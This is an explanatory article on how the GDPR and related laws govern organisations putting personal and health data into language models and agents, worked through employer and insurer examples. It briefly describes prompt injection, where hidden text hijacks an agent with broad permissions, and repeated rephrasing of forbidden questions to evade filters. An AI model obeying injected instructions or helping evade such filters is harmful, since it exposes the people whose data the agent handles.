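# Data protection law and the use of large language models on sensitive data in organisations

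## What does data protection law cover when an organisation uses a language model?

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. European legislators wrote the first such laws in the 1970s, when governments and companies began to keep their records in computer databases. The most influential today is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 2018; the United Kingdom keeps its own version. The GDPR gives people the right to see and correct the information an organisation holds about them, and in some cases to have it deleted. The organisation needs a lawful basis, one of six listed in the regulation, for every use of this information, and may use only as much as the purpose requires.

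A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. After training on a very large body of writing, it can summarise a file, draft a reply, pull the figures out of a contract or answer questions about a stack of documents. Much office work is of this kind, and much of the text is about people, such as medical files, loan applications, social workers' case notes and personnel records. An organisation that wants a model to do this work therefore needs to know what the law permits and how far it slows automation down.

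### The basic terms

When a personnel officer asks an AI assistant to summarise an employee's sickness absences over the past year and draft a letter inviting her to a meeting, the request involves every basic term of data protection law.

*Personal data* means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes the employee's name, her staff number, the dates of her absences and her manager's remark that she seems unmotivated. The information does not have to be private or true. It also does not have to include a name, because "the only electrician on the night shift" identifies someone to her colleagues.

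*Processing* means any operation on personal data, by hand or by machine, including collection, storage and alteration. Storing the absence record was processing even before anyone asked about it, and so is producing the assistant's summary. Letting a model read a file counts even if nobody keeps the result.

The European Commission defines the *controller* as the organisation that decides "why" and "how" to process the data. Here that is the employer. The personnel officer acts on the employer's behalf, and typing the request does not make the officer a separate controller.

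A *processor*, such as the cloud company that runs a model for an employer, handles personal data on the controller's instructions. Which company is the processor can depend on how the customer bought the service. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, names itself in its documentation page *API and data retention* as the processor for customers who use its own interface. Amazon is the processor for customers who reach the same models through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud marketplace.

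*Special category data* are the kinds of personal data that the GDPR protects most. Article 9 lists data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, along with genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. A doctor's note in an employee's file is special category data, but her salary and bank details are not, although most people would call them sensitive.

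### One request, step by step

The officer's prompt contains a name and an instruction. If the employer uses Copilot, Microsoft's assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, the service saves the prompt and the answer in the same mailbox as the officer's emails and Teams chats. A lawyer who searches the mailbox during a dispute will find them unless the search filters them out. The employer controls this copy, and its administrators set how long to keep it, but the officer can delete the chat history.

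Before sending a prompt to the model, the assistant searches for relevant documents and adds their text to the prompt. This step is called retrieval. Microsoft says that Copilot searches the emails, chats and documents that the user has permission to open. Retrieval sharply increases the amount of personal data involved. The officer typed one name, but the model's input may now include doctor's notes, a manager's emails and a complaint that mentions two other colleagues. The originals stay where they were and follow the employer's own deletion schedule, while the extracts are sent to the model with the prompt. Because the search covers whatever the user has permission to open, it also includes any folder that somebody once shared with the whole company by mistake.

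The model then computes its answer, usually on the supplier's servers. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, do not change. Microsoft describes the models as "stateless", meaning that they store neither prompts nor answers. The servers may still store some data temporarily. OpenAI, for example, may keep intermediate calculations in encrypted form for up to 24 hours so that the next question about the same documents takes less computation.

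The model's output is also personal data, and some of it may be new. The summary might include a pattern that no document stated, such as absences clustering on Mondays. It might also be wrong. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), a report by the EDPB Support Pool of Experts, lists inaccurate answers and unintended disclosure among the risks at this stage. Outside contractors wrote the report for the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, and it does not represent the board's official position. Once the officer saves the letter in the personnel file, any error in it stays on the employee's record for as long as the employer keeps the file.

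The supplier usually keeps its own copy of the data. OpenAI logs the prompts and answers of customers who use its programming interface and by default keeps them for up to 30 days to detect misuse. Some features store more, such as saved conversations, which remain until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's retention periods are less clear. Its *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives automatic deletion within 30 days as the standard, whereas its developer documentation describes conversation content as "not retained by default", except for its strongest models. A customer who needs a definite retention period should get it from the contract.

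Customers with sensitive files often ask for zero data retention, a contract term under which the supplier does not store inputs and outputs once it has returned the answer. Since 9 June 2026, however, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, unless it expressly authorises an exception. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests, for instance when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one will work. OpenAI still offers zero retention to customers it approves, but can withdraw it for particular models and customers on written notice. A hospital or law firm that insists on zero retention may therefore have to do without some of the strongest models.

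The supplier's employees may also read some of the prompts and answers. Microsoft's automated systems look for signs of misuse and may select a sample of prompts and answers for review, first by AI models and then, if necessary, by authorised staff. For models that run in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), those staff are also located there. Anthropic keeps flagged exchanges for up to two years and the scores from its safety filters for up to seven. Such filters are unlikely to flag a summary of sick days, but they may well flag the files of social workers, psychiatrists and police officers, who routinely write about violence and abuse.

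Finally, the data may be used for training. OpenAI has not trained its models on data from its programming interface since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Microsoft likewise requires the customer's permission. An employer can still fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the employer's own data, such as several thousand old personnel letters. OpenAI keeps the uploaded files until the customer deletes them. Microsoft reserves the fine-tuned model for the customer, who can delete it at any time. The employer then has to keep track of the letters both in the uploaded files and, to the extent the model has memorised them, in its weights.

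All these periods come from the suppliers' own descriptions of their terms. Approved Microsoft customers can check a setting that reads "false" when Microsoft has switched off storage for human review, but Microsoft also supplies that value.

### What an agent adds

An agent is a language model that can call tools and act in other systems over many steps. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), is the most detailed regulatory account of agents so far. Its main example is an agent that finds a business trip in an employee's calendar, contacts hotels, checks exchange rates, transport and the weather, buys the tickets and sends the employee an itinerary. The AEPD recommends first considering how the law would apply if an office assistant or an outside travel agency did the same job with the same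 data. Most of the legal analysis would be identical, and the remaining differences are what the agent changes.

Tool calls are one such part. Each call to an outside service discloses information, often without the user noticing, because the call is only an intermediate step. In an example from Microsoft's 2024 documentation for Copilot, a user who is considering acquiring a company called Fabrikam asks for a summary of its finances, and Copilot sends the search queries "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials" to Bing. Microsoft first removes the identifiers of the user and the customer, but the queries still disclose a trace of a confidential plan to an outside service.

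The services that an AI agent sends data to can have different roles under data protection law. According to the AEPD, a service that supplies exchange rates and cannot link the request to anyone has no role. A translation service that receives personal data to carry out the controller's task is a processor. An insurer that receives a patient's bill from a hospital's agent is a controller in its own right. The organisation has to determine and document the role of every service the agent can reach.

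A language model has no memory of its own, so developers give an agent built on one a store for facts about users, records of past cases and rules for its tasks. They can keep everything in a single pool or divide it by task, case and user. In a single pool, a note that an employee is often ill in winter, saved while the agent was arranging cover for her shifts, could turn up when a manager asks about promotions. Activity logs are a second kind of memory. When one model serves many tasks, its log gathers personal data from all of them, and the AEPD warns that this increases both the risk of profiling and the damage from a leak. People keep their rights to see, correct and erase their data in both kinds of memory, so developers have to make this technically possible from the start.

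Agents also need access to systems and data, and are often given a lot of it. An agent reads a mailbox or queries a customer database using the employee's credentials or its own account, and some agents can view the employee's screen and move the cursor. An attacker can gain control of an agent through, for instance, prompt injection, in which the model wrongly follows text hidden in a message as an instruction. If the agent's permissions are broad, the attacker can then use it to get from one system into the next.

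Using agents also lengthens data retention. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the sessions of agents they host until the customer deletes them, and exclude these sessions from zero data retention. Outside tools that an agent calls keep data under their own terms.

An agent does not always handle personal data worse than a person would. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one name. A human assistant has the same choice, and in both cases the outcome depends on the instructions.

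### Four duties that people confuse

A company lawyer who says "we can't put that into an AI" may be relying on any of four duties, and a fix for one often does not address the others.

Data protection law protects the people the data is about. It limits what an organisation can use their data for, how much it can use and how long it can keep it. An employer that feeds sick notes to a language model to choose whom to dismiss can break the law even if the model runs on the employer's own secure server and no documents leak.

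Duties of secrecy protect a relationship or the owner of the information. Doctors and lawyers owe them to their patients and clients under professional rules, and companies agree to them in contracts with each other. They cover information of any sort. An engineer who pastes a secret alloy recipe into a chatbot may breach a confidentiality agreement, even though the GDPR does not apply to the recipe. Secrecy and data protection duties can also conflict, so Article 90 of the GDPR allows member states to adjust the powers of data protection authorities to investigate organisations bound by professional secrecy.

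Information security protects data and systems from intruders, loss and tampering. It overlaps with data protection because Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures that match the risk. But securing personal data does not give an organisation the right to use it, and information security also covers data that isn't personal, such as an alloy recipe.

The GDPR sets conditions on sending personal data out of the European Economic Area but contains no general requirement to store data in Europe. Some national rules and procurement contracts go further and require local storage. Suppliers can store data in one country and process it in another, so buyers should check their offers for both. OpenAI will store customers' content in Canada, Japan or the United Kingdom, among other places, but offers to run the model within the chosen region only for the United States, Europe and the United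 Arab Emirates. Under its "Global" option, Microsoft keeps stored data in the customer's chosen geography but may process prompts in any geography where the model is available.

### European and American privacy law

Europe has one general law, the GDPR, which applies to all personal data held by organisations in any sector, with stricter conditions for special categories of data and additional rules in some sectors. A company established in the EU must follow it wherever the processing takes place, and so must a foreign company that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also covers personal information across sectors.

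The United States has separate federal privacy laws for particular sectors, and individual states have passed their own. In its assurances to business customers, OpenAI lists support for the GDPR as well as HIPAA, which covers health information, FERPA, which covers student records, and the CCPA, California's consumer privacy law. For an American organisation, the law that applies to a record depends on who holds it and in what capacity.

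Which law covers an employee's sick note can depend on who holds it. In the United States, HIPAA covers the copy at her doctor's practice but generally not the copy in her employer's personnel file, although disability law requires employers to keep some medical records confidential. In Europe, the GDPR treats both copies as special category data.

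## When does the GDPR allow personal data to be put into a language model?

The GDPR does not completely prohibit putting any type of personal data into a language model. Even a psychiatrist's notes can lawfully go into a prompt if the organisation has a purpose that covers the use, a lawful basis and a further condition for special category data, uses no more data than the purpose needs, and informs the people concerned. The organisation must meet all of these conditions, so a bank with a good reason to use its customers' data still breaks the law if it gives the model more than the task needs.

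All of these conditions apply to an insurer that wants a model to read injury claims and draft settlement letters. Suppose a car hits a cyclist, who breaks her wrist and claims compensation from the driver's insurer. Her claim file contains a surgeon's report on the wrist, ten years of records from her family doctor, payslips that prove her lost earnings, her bank details, two witness statements, a police report on the driver and the claims handler's notes. The insurer's first design puts the whole file into the prompt with an instruction to draft an offer. A claims handler sets the amount, checks the draft and sends it.

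The main EU guidance is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which answers questions from the Irish supervisory authority about AI models. It covers legitimate interest and unlawfully trained models at length. It expressly does not analyse the rules on compatible purposes, special category data or impact assessments, which matter a great deal for a file full of medical reports. The insurer has to work from the regulation, court judgments and national guidance to apply these rules.

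### The purpose

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation (Article 5), an organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with them. The cyclist gave the insurer her records so that it could assess and pay her claim, and drafting the offer is part of that. The purpose stays the same when the insurer replaces a template with a language model, so the letters pass this test easily.

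Other uses of the same files are harder to justify. The IT department might want to fine-tune the model on 20,000 closed claims so that its drafts sound more like the insurer's letters. The life insurance department might want to set premiums using medical conditions that the model extracts from claim files. Claimants did not supply their records for either purpose. Unless they consent to the new use or a specific law allows it, the insurer has to apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4). It must consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

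Using the files to set life insurance premiums almost certainly fails the test. The data are medical, the cyclist dealt with the insurer as an opponent and not as a customer, and she could have to pay more or be unable to buy cover. Fine-tuning is harder to judge. It is closely linked to claims handling, and the consequences are small if the model learns only the insurer's tone. But models can memorise parts of their training text, and these files contain a lot of health data. An insurer that trains only on the letters it sent out, after replacing names and medical details with placeholders, has a much better case than one that trains on complete files.

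The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns organisations against describing their purposes very broadly from the start to avoid the compatibility test. The warning appears in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on AI agents. According to A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, the report is not formal guidance but shows how the regulator thinks. A privacy notice that mentions only "using AI to improve our services" would cover almost anything the insurer might do, so it specifies very little.

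Agents make purposes harder to define, because one agent can carry out many tasks in different areas. CIANum, France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, adds in *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026) that an agent's autonomy can weaken the link between a new operation and the lawful basis the organisation originally chose. If the insurer tells an agent to "settle this claim", the agent might look for the cyclist's holiday photos, and the insurer would then need to justify a collection of data that nobody had planned.

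### The lawful basis

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six lawful bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interest. The EDPB stresses that none ranks above the others. The organisation has to choose the one that fits.

If the driver claims under his own accident policy, the insurer can rely on contract as its legal basis, because it needs his data to perform its contract with him. It has no contract with the cyclist. Legal obligation fits the cyclist's claim better, since EU motor insurance law gives insurers three months to make a reasoned offer when they accept liability and the damage has been quantified. But the obligation is to make the offer, and insurers did that for decades without language models. For claimants like the cyclist, legitimate interest is the most natural basis for using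 one.

Consent often fails as a lawful basis because it is valid only if the person gives it freely, and they can withdraw it at any time. Recital 43, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, adds that consent should not serve as a lawful basis where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation.

Employment is the standard example of such an imbalance. Suppose the insurer wants to record how long each claims handler spends checking the model's drafts, and asks the handlers to consent. A handler with an appraisal coming up will probably sign even if she dislikes the idea. If she refuses or later withdraws her consent, the insurer must leave her out, and the monitoring is of little use if half the department does the same. Employers therefore usually need another legal basis. They must also check national employment law, because Article 88 lets member states add their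 own rules on employees' data.

Consent at work can be valid if refusing has no adverse consequences. For instance, the insurer could offer handlers a model that imitates their writing style, as long as those who decline get the same work and appraisals. The cyclist's position is closer to that of the monitored handler. She is waiting for money, and ticking a box labelled "I agree to the use of AI" is not a real choice if it is the quickest way to get paid.

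### Legitimate interest, step by step

Legitimate interest permits processing that an organisation needs for its own or someone else's interests, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh them. The test has three steps, and the organisation has to document all of them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024*, published for consultation in October 2024, warn against treating legitimate interest either as a last resort or as an automatic choice. The European Commission's November 2025 proposals would add a clause on AI to this basis.

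**Is the interest legitimate?** The interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real and present, not speculative. The EDPB's examples include a conversational agent that assists users and a system that detects fraud. An insurer's interest in "drafting settlement letters faster so that claimants are paid sooner" should pass. "Exploring the potential of AI in claims" is too vague, and an insurer that cannot be more specific is not ready to put medical files into a model.

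**Is the processing necessary?** The organisation has to show that the processing serves the interest and that there is no less intrusive way to do so. The insurer's obvious alternative is a template with fields for the injury, the dates and the amount.

The Opinion refers to alternatives that would achieve the purpose "just as effectively", but a footnote quotes a stricter view from Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who advised the EU's Court of Justice in a 2008 case about a German register of foreign nationals. On his view, an alternative only has to work adequately, even if the more intrusive system is more convenient. The difference matters to the insurer because a template is probably adequate for a simple wrist fracture, but much less likely to be adequate for a claim with six injuries, four specialists and 400 pages of reports. An insurer that wanted to be safe on either reading would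 start with the complicated claims.

**Do the claimant's interests outweigh the insurer's?** Most of the Opinion's detail concerns this balancing test. The authority considers the nature of the data, the context, the likely consequences, the number of people affected, their vulnerability and their relationship with the organisation. Financial and location data can weigh heavily even though Article 9 does not list them. Benefits to the person also count, so the insurer can point out that the cyclist may get her money sooner. But she is injured, the data are medical, and the insurer has a financial interest in paying her less.

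People's reasonable expectations also count in the test. The cyclist expects the insurer's staff to read her surgeon's report, but she may not expect a technology company's servers to process it. Telling her helps, though the EDPB says that meeting the notice requirements does not by itself prove that she expects it.

If the balance goes against the organisation, it can add safeguards. Only measures beyond what the GDPR requires count, so encrypting the files does not help the insurer if the law already obliges it to do so. The insurer could add a filter that stops drafts from mentioning other people, or let any claimant ask for a letter written without the model. It could also publish its balancing test, and the EDPB suggests that authorities should take publication into account.

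People have a right to object to processing that relies on legitimate interest. In the insurer's case, however, the claimant has to give reasons relating to her own situation, and the insurer may continue if it needs the data for a legal claim. An unconditional opt-out would therefore give her more than the law requires.

The Opinion offers organisations little certainty. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Lölfing, a technology lawyer at Bird & Bird, counts 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the Opinion, and expects national authorities to diverge. An insurer that follows the three steps carefully will have a defensible file, but it cannot know whether every authority will agree with its conclusion.

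### The extra condition for health data

Using special category data requires both a lawful basis and an exception to the prohibition in Article 9. The exception for establishing, exercising or defending legal claims best fits the cyclist's claim. Recital 52 extends it to out-of-court procedures, so the insurer can rely on it before she sues.

This exception is less certain to cover the driver's claim under his own accident policy, particularly if nobody disputes the claim. Insurers then often rely on explicit consent or on national law. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018, for example, has a condition for insurance that covers claims handling. The rules in EU member states differ, so an insurance group that uses the same model in several countries may need a different condition in each.

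Special category data can also appear outside the medical reports. A payslip can show a deduction for trade union dues, and a German one can show church tax, which reveals the employee's religion. In a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the Article 9 prohibition covers the whole set unless an exception applies. If the insurer cannot separate the wrist report from the payslips and the old medical records, it therefore has to treat the entire file as health data, which gives it a strong reason to sort documents as they arrive.

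The legal claims exception covers only what the insurer needs for the claim. That includes the surgeon's findings, but it includes an eight-year-old prescription for antidepressants only if the cyclist is claiming for psychological harm or the insurer can show some other connection to the accident. The exception does not cover fine-tuning on closed files, even if the insurer thinks it passed the compatibility test, because training a model is not necessary for a claim that the insurer has already settled. To fine-tune on those files, the insurer would need explicit consent or another exception under national law, or would have to remove the health data first.

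Models can also create special category data, for example by inferring from a list of medicines a diagnosis that no document mentions. The ICO wants organisations to assess beforehand whether this could happen. They then need either to have an Article 9 condition for the inference and tell people about it, or to restrict the system technically so that it does not make such inferences. The ICO also doubts that explicit consent will work for agents unless people have a genuine choice, such as a version of the service that works properly without the sensitive data. For the insurer, that would mean having a handler write the letter without the model, just as quickly.

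The insurer also cannot assume that it may use a claimant's social media posts. Article 9 has an exception for data that people have manifestly made public, but the Court of Justice considers whether they intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to everyone. A photo of the cyclist's physiotherapy session that she shared with 40 friends would not qualify. The police report raises a separate problem because it records that the driver had been drinking, and Article 10 allows the use of data about criminal offences only under official control or where a law authorises it.

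### How much of the file the model may read

Data minimisation means using only data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. Everything in the file may be relevant to the claim, but the model only has to draft one letter, after a handler has accepted liability and decided on the amount. The insurer should therefore check whether the draft needs each item in the file.

| Item in the file | Extra legal condition | Does the draft need it? | What the model receives |
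|---|---|---|---|
| Name and address | None | Only in the finished letter | A placeholder that the claims system fills in later |
| Surgeon's report on the wrist | Article 9: legal claims | Yes | Findings, treatment and prognosis |
| Family doctor's records | Article 9: legal claims, for relevant entries only | Only entries about the same arm | Passages that a handler has approved |
| Payslips | Article 9 if they show union dues or church tax | Only the loss of earnings | One total from the claims software |
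| Bank details | None | No | Nothing |
| Witness statements | None, unless they contain sensitive data | No, once the insurer accepts liability | Nothing |
| Police report | Article 10 | No, once the insurer accepts liability | Nothing |
| Handler's notes | Depends on their content | No | Nothing |

In the new design, the claims system assembles a short brief with the injury, the prognosis, the lost earnings and the amount of the offer, and the model turns it into a letter. If the supplier keeps the prompt for 30 days, it keeps a page about a broken wrist instead of a decade of someone's medical history. Replacing names does not make the brief anonymous, because the insurer can still link it to the cyclist. All the other conditions therefore continue to apply.

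Many developers would object that this makes the model worse. Language models often do better with more context, and nobody can tell in advance which page will matter. The family doctor's records might mention an earlier fracture of the same wrist, which could change the estimate of how much of the injury the accident caused. Without that entry, the model would draft a confident letter that is wrong. Companies and experts whom the ICO consulted said that agents can do much less without enough data, systems and tools. Some favoured giving agents broad access from the start so that they learn and perform better.

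The ICO replies that organisations need a justifiable reason for each kind of access they give an agent, and should not give access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". It compares this to the principle of least privilege in computer security, under which each user or program gets only the access that its task requires. CIANum agrees and suggests giving each agent a separate memory with entries that expire. Some of those the ICO consulted proposed a compromise in which people gradually give a system access to more data once it has proved reliable.

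The developers may still be right about performance, and the ICO admits it is unclear which technical measures will reconcile good results with proper handling of data. But minimisation allows context that a task needs. If older records about the wrist change the offer, they are necessary and the insurer may give them to the model. The insurer could check this by drafting letters for a sample of closed claims with and without the older records, and counting how often handlers have to correct each version. If the older records make no difference, the insurer has no reason to include them.

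Finding the relevant entries in ten years of records is still a problem, because a language model that searches the records has to process all of them, and the GDPR counts that as processing too. CNIL, the French supervisory authority, says in its questions and answers on generative AI that an organisation which connects a model to its own document store is responsible for the personal data in it. The insurer could use an ordinary keyword search first, or run the search on its own machines. It would be better to ask the family doctor only for records about the arm, so that the unrelated prescriptions never reach the insurer.

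### What the people concerned must be told

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation to tell people why it uses their data, on what lawful basis, who receives the data, how long it keeps them and what rights people have. When the cyclist fills in the claim form, the insurer must give her this information straight away. For data that come from her doctor or the police, it generally has up to one month. It must also tell her before it uses the data for a different purpose.

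The two articles do not explicitly require the notice to mention a language model unless the system makes certain automated decisions. But the insurer must name the recipients of the data, or at least their categories, and these include the supplier that runs the model. The EDPB also expects information about AI models to be accessible and easy to understand. The cyclist would learn far more from a sentence such as "We use a language model run by an outside company to draft letters, and a claims handler checks every draft" than from a reference to "IT service providers". The clearer sentence would also support the insurer's argument about her reasonable expectations.

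The file also contains data about the witnesses, the driver and the surgeon, who all have rights over their own data. The ICO warns of "invisible processing" when people do not know that an organisation is using information about them. Minimisation saves work here, because if the witness statements never go into the model, the insurer does not have to explain to the witnesses what the model does with them.

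For agents, CIANum recommends a more detailed record that lets users see, for every task, which personal data the system used, which agents and outside services took part, and in what order. This goes beyond the usual privacy notice, but without such a record the insurer would struggle to tell a claimant where her medical report went.

### If the supplier trained the model unlawfully

An organisation can handle its own files lawfully and still use a model that its supplier trained on personal data from the web without a valid lawful basis. Would that make the insurer's letters unlawful?

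According to the EDPB, unlawful training of a model does not automatically make the insurer's later use of it unlawful. The effect depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data from its training. If the supplier can show that the model is anonymous, which is a demanding test, the unlawful training should not affect the insurer's use. The insurer must still follow the GDPR for the claim files it puts into the model.

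If the model does contain personal data, the insurer has to be able to show that it made an appropriate assessment before using the model. The EDPB mentions checking where the training data came from, for instance whether it came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The greater the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the check has to be. An insurer that relies on legitimate interest must also include the unlawful training in its balancing test. It can consider how serious the infringement was and whether the model has filters that stop it from disclosing training data.

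Under the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, suppliers of high-risk systems have to declare that their systems comply with EU data protection law. Authorities can take this declaration into account, but the EDPB does not regard it as conclusive. CNIL makes users responsible for asking the supplier whether its system complies with the GDPR.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which the board published for public consultation in July, give buyers better questions to ask. Buyers can ask whether the supplier defined precisely what it would collect, filtered out certain categories of data, skipped websites that clearly objected to scraping, and replaced or pseudonymised personal data before training. Few customers can verify the answers, and the Opinion does not say how far they may rely on a supplier's word. The insurer can at least keep the answers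 on file to show an authority that it asked.

The insurer also has a practical reason to ask, because an authority can order a supplier to erase some or all of its training data or, if proportionate, the model itself. National law may go further. Italy's data protection code, for example, bars the use of data processed in breach of the rules. An insurer that has built its claims department around one model should therefore be able to switch to another.

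### The impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a written impact assessment before an organisation starts any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people. It names three cases in particular: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions, large-scale use of special category or criminal offence data, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. National authorities publish lists of further cases. Guidelines from 2017, which the EDPB has endorsed, add nine signs of high risk, including sensitive data, vulnerable people and innovative technology. Under these guidelines, processing that shows two of the signs usually needs an assessment.

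An insurer that runs thousands of injury claims a year through a language model therefore needs an assessment, while a company that uses the same model to polish its press releases generally does not. CNIL similarly describes helping employees to write as less risky than helping them to make decisions about customers. The insurer's system falls between the two because its letters contain decisions that handlers have made.

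The assessment must contain at least four things:

- **A systematic description of the processing and its purposes.** The insurer describes the path from the claims system to the supplier and back, including every stored copy.
- **An assessment of necessity and proportionality.** This is where the insurer explains why a template will not do, and why the model needs each item in the brief.
- **An assessment of the risks to people.** The model might invent a complication in the cyclist's recovery, or mention an old pregnancy in a letter that her partner opens.
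- **The measures against those risks.** Here they include the short brief, the output filter and the handler's check.

The organisation must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and where appropriate seek the views of the people concerned. The insurer might talk to a patients' organisation or to lawyers who represent injured claimants. The organisation must also review the assessment when the risk changes.

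Supervisory authorities have so far used their own forms and guides. The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), adopted for consultation in March, would give organisations a common form. It has separate fields for the personal data, the purposes, and any secondary or compatible uses. An insurer that fills in the last field honestly has to mention its fine-tuning plan at the start, while the plan can still be changed.

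Most assessments never go to an authority, because Article 36 requires the organisation to consult its supervisory authority only if the risk would remain high despite the measures it plans to take. The authority then has up to eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law, and can extend this by six weeks for complex cases. It can also ban the processing or use its other powers.

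With the short brief and a handler who checks every letter, the insurer could reasonably conclude that no high risk remains. If it decided to send letters unchecked, it would have to reopen the assessment, because a seriously injured claimant might accept an offer based on an invented prognosis. If the insurer found no way to reduce that risk, it would have to consult the authority before sending any unchecked letters.

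## Does removing names, or training a model on the data, take it outside the law?

Removing names or training a model on the data usually does not take it outside the law. An organisation that replaces the names in a file but can restore them still holds personal data, and in the EDPB's view so does the cloud company that runs a model for it. The law is less settled for trained models, because European authorities have disagreed about whether a model contains the personal data it was trained on. For the insurer that wants to fine-tune a model on 20,000 closed injury claims, the answer determines whether the model counts as ordinary software or as another copy of its claimants' medical histories.

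### Pseudonymised and anonymous data

If the insurer replaces the injured cyclist's name with "Claimant 4471" and keeps the list that links numbers to names on a separate server, the GDPR calls this pseudonymisation. Nobody can connect the file to her without the list, but the file is still personal data because the list exists. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data.

Deleting the list would not necessarily make the file anonymous. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026, count a person as identified once someone can distinguish her from others in a given context and so treat her differently. The cyclist's age, injury and accident date could be enough for that.

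Data count as anonymous if the chance of identifying someone is insignificant, even if it is not zero. In judging that chance, an organisation may disregard methods that are impossible, that take disproportionate time, money and labour, or that the law prohibits. The EDPB reads these exceptions narrowly. A clause in a contract does not count as a legal prohibition. A business partner who lacks the skill to re-identify people but could easily hire someone who has it counts as able to do so. Even a real legal prohibition carries little weight if the data attract criminals and the servers are badly protected. Anonymous data can also become personal again when better techniques or newly leaked data make identification likely.

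Anonymising a file is itself processing, so it needs a lawful basis and, for medical records, an Article 9 exception. The EDPB presumes that the basis and exception for the original processing also cover anonymisation if it is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose. An insurer that anonymises old claims to train a model has a new purpose and has to justify the anonymisation separately.

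### EDPS v SRB

The leading judgment on pseudonymised data arose from the collapse of Spain's Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body responsible for failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive the comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, but the EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023.

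On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set the General Court's judgment aside. According to the press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so the comments were information about the people who wrote them. But if the codes effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, pseudonymised data may not be personal data for that recipient. This did not help the SRB, because its duty to inform people about recipients arose when it collected the comments, and it knew then who had written them.

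The Court sent the case back to the General Court, but the parties then withdrew it, as LaCasse reported in *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court*, so no court has settled whether Deloitte could have identified the commenters. The digital rights network EDRi cautions in *When data relate to us* that the dataset was unusual, because the SRB had aggregated and coded the comments to prevent anyone from singling people out. An injury claim with ten years of medical records is far easier to trace to a person.

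Based on the ruling, the law firm Osborne Clarke expects in *IT and data* that recipients who cannot reasonably re-identify anyone will generally be able to treat such datasets as non-personal. It notes that the UK regulator takes a similar line. The EDPB makes a large exception for recipients working on the controller's behalf. Their data counts as personal if the controller can identify people. The board reasons that companies could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing. The law firm Covington, in *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (Inside Privacy, 2026), calls this striking because the SRB had itself shared its data with a processor, a point the Court was unable to consider.

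Applied to the insurer's coded claim files, the draft guidelines give these results:

| Who holds the coded files | Whose ability to identify people counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer, which has the list of names | The insurer's | Personal data |
| A cloud supplier that runs a model on the insurer's instructions | The insurer's | Personal data |
| A university that uses the files for its own research | The university's, including anyone it is likely to pass them to | Possibly anonymous for the university |
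| The public, after the insurer posts the files online | Every reader's, including investigative journalists' | Almost certainly personal data |

The second row covers most business use of language models. An insurer that strips names from its prompts before they reach the supplier still needs a processor contract and must still follow the rules on sending data abroad. Stripping the names is still worthwhile because a leak from the supplier would do less harm. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, so the EDPB may still change its position. The European Commission has separately proposed writing a version of the Court's approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data.

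### The two American routes

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, defines two ways for hospitals to de-identify data. Data de-identified in either way are no longer protected health information, so HIPAA does not stop a hospital from putting them into a language model.

Under the "safe harbor" route, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier relating to the patient and to her relatives, employers and household members. These identifiers include names, telephone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, full-face photographs, every part of a date except the year, and most geographical units smaller than a state. The 18th type covers any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains.

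The other route requires an expert with suitable statistical knowledge to conclude that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is very small, and to document the analysis. This takes more work, but it can preserve details that safe harbor would remove. For example, a hospital studying how long patients wait for surgery needs exact dates, and an expert might approve them if the other details are coarse enough.

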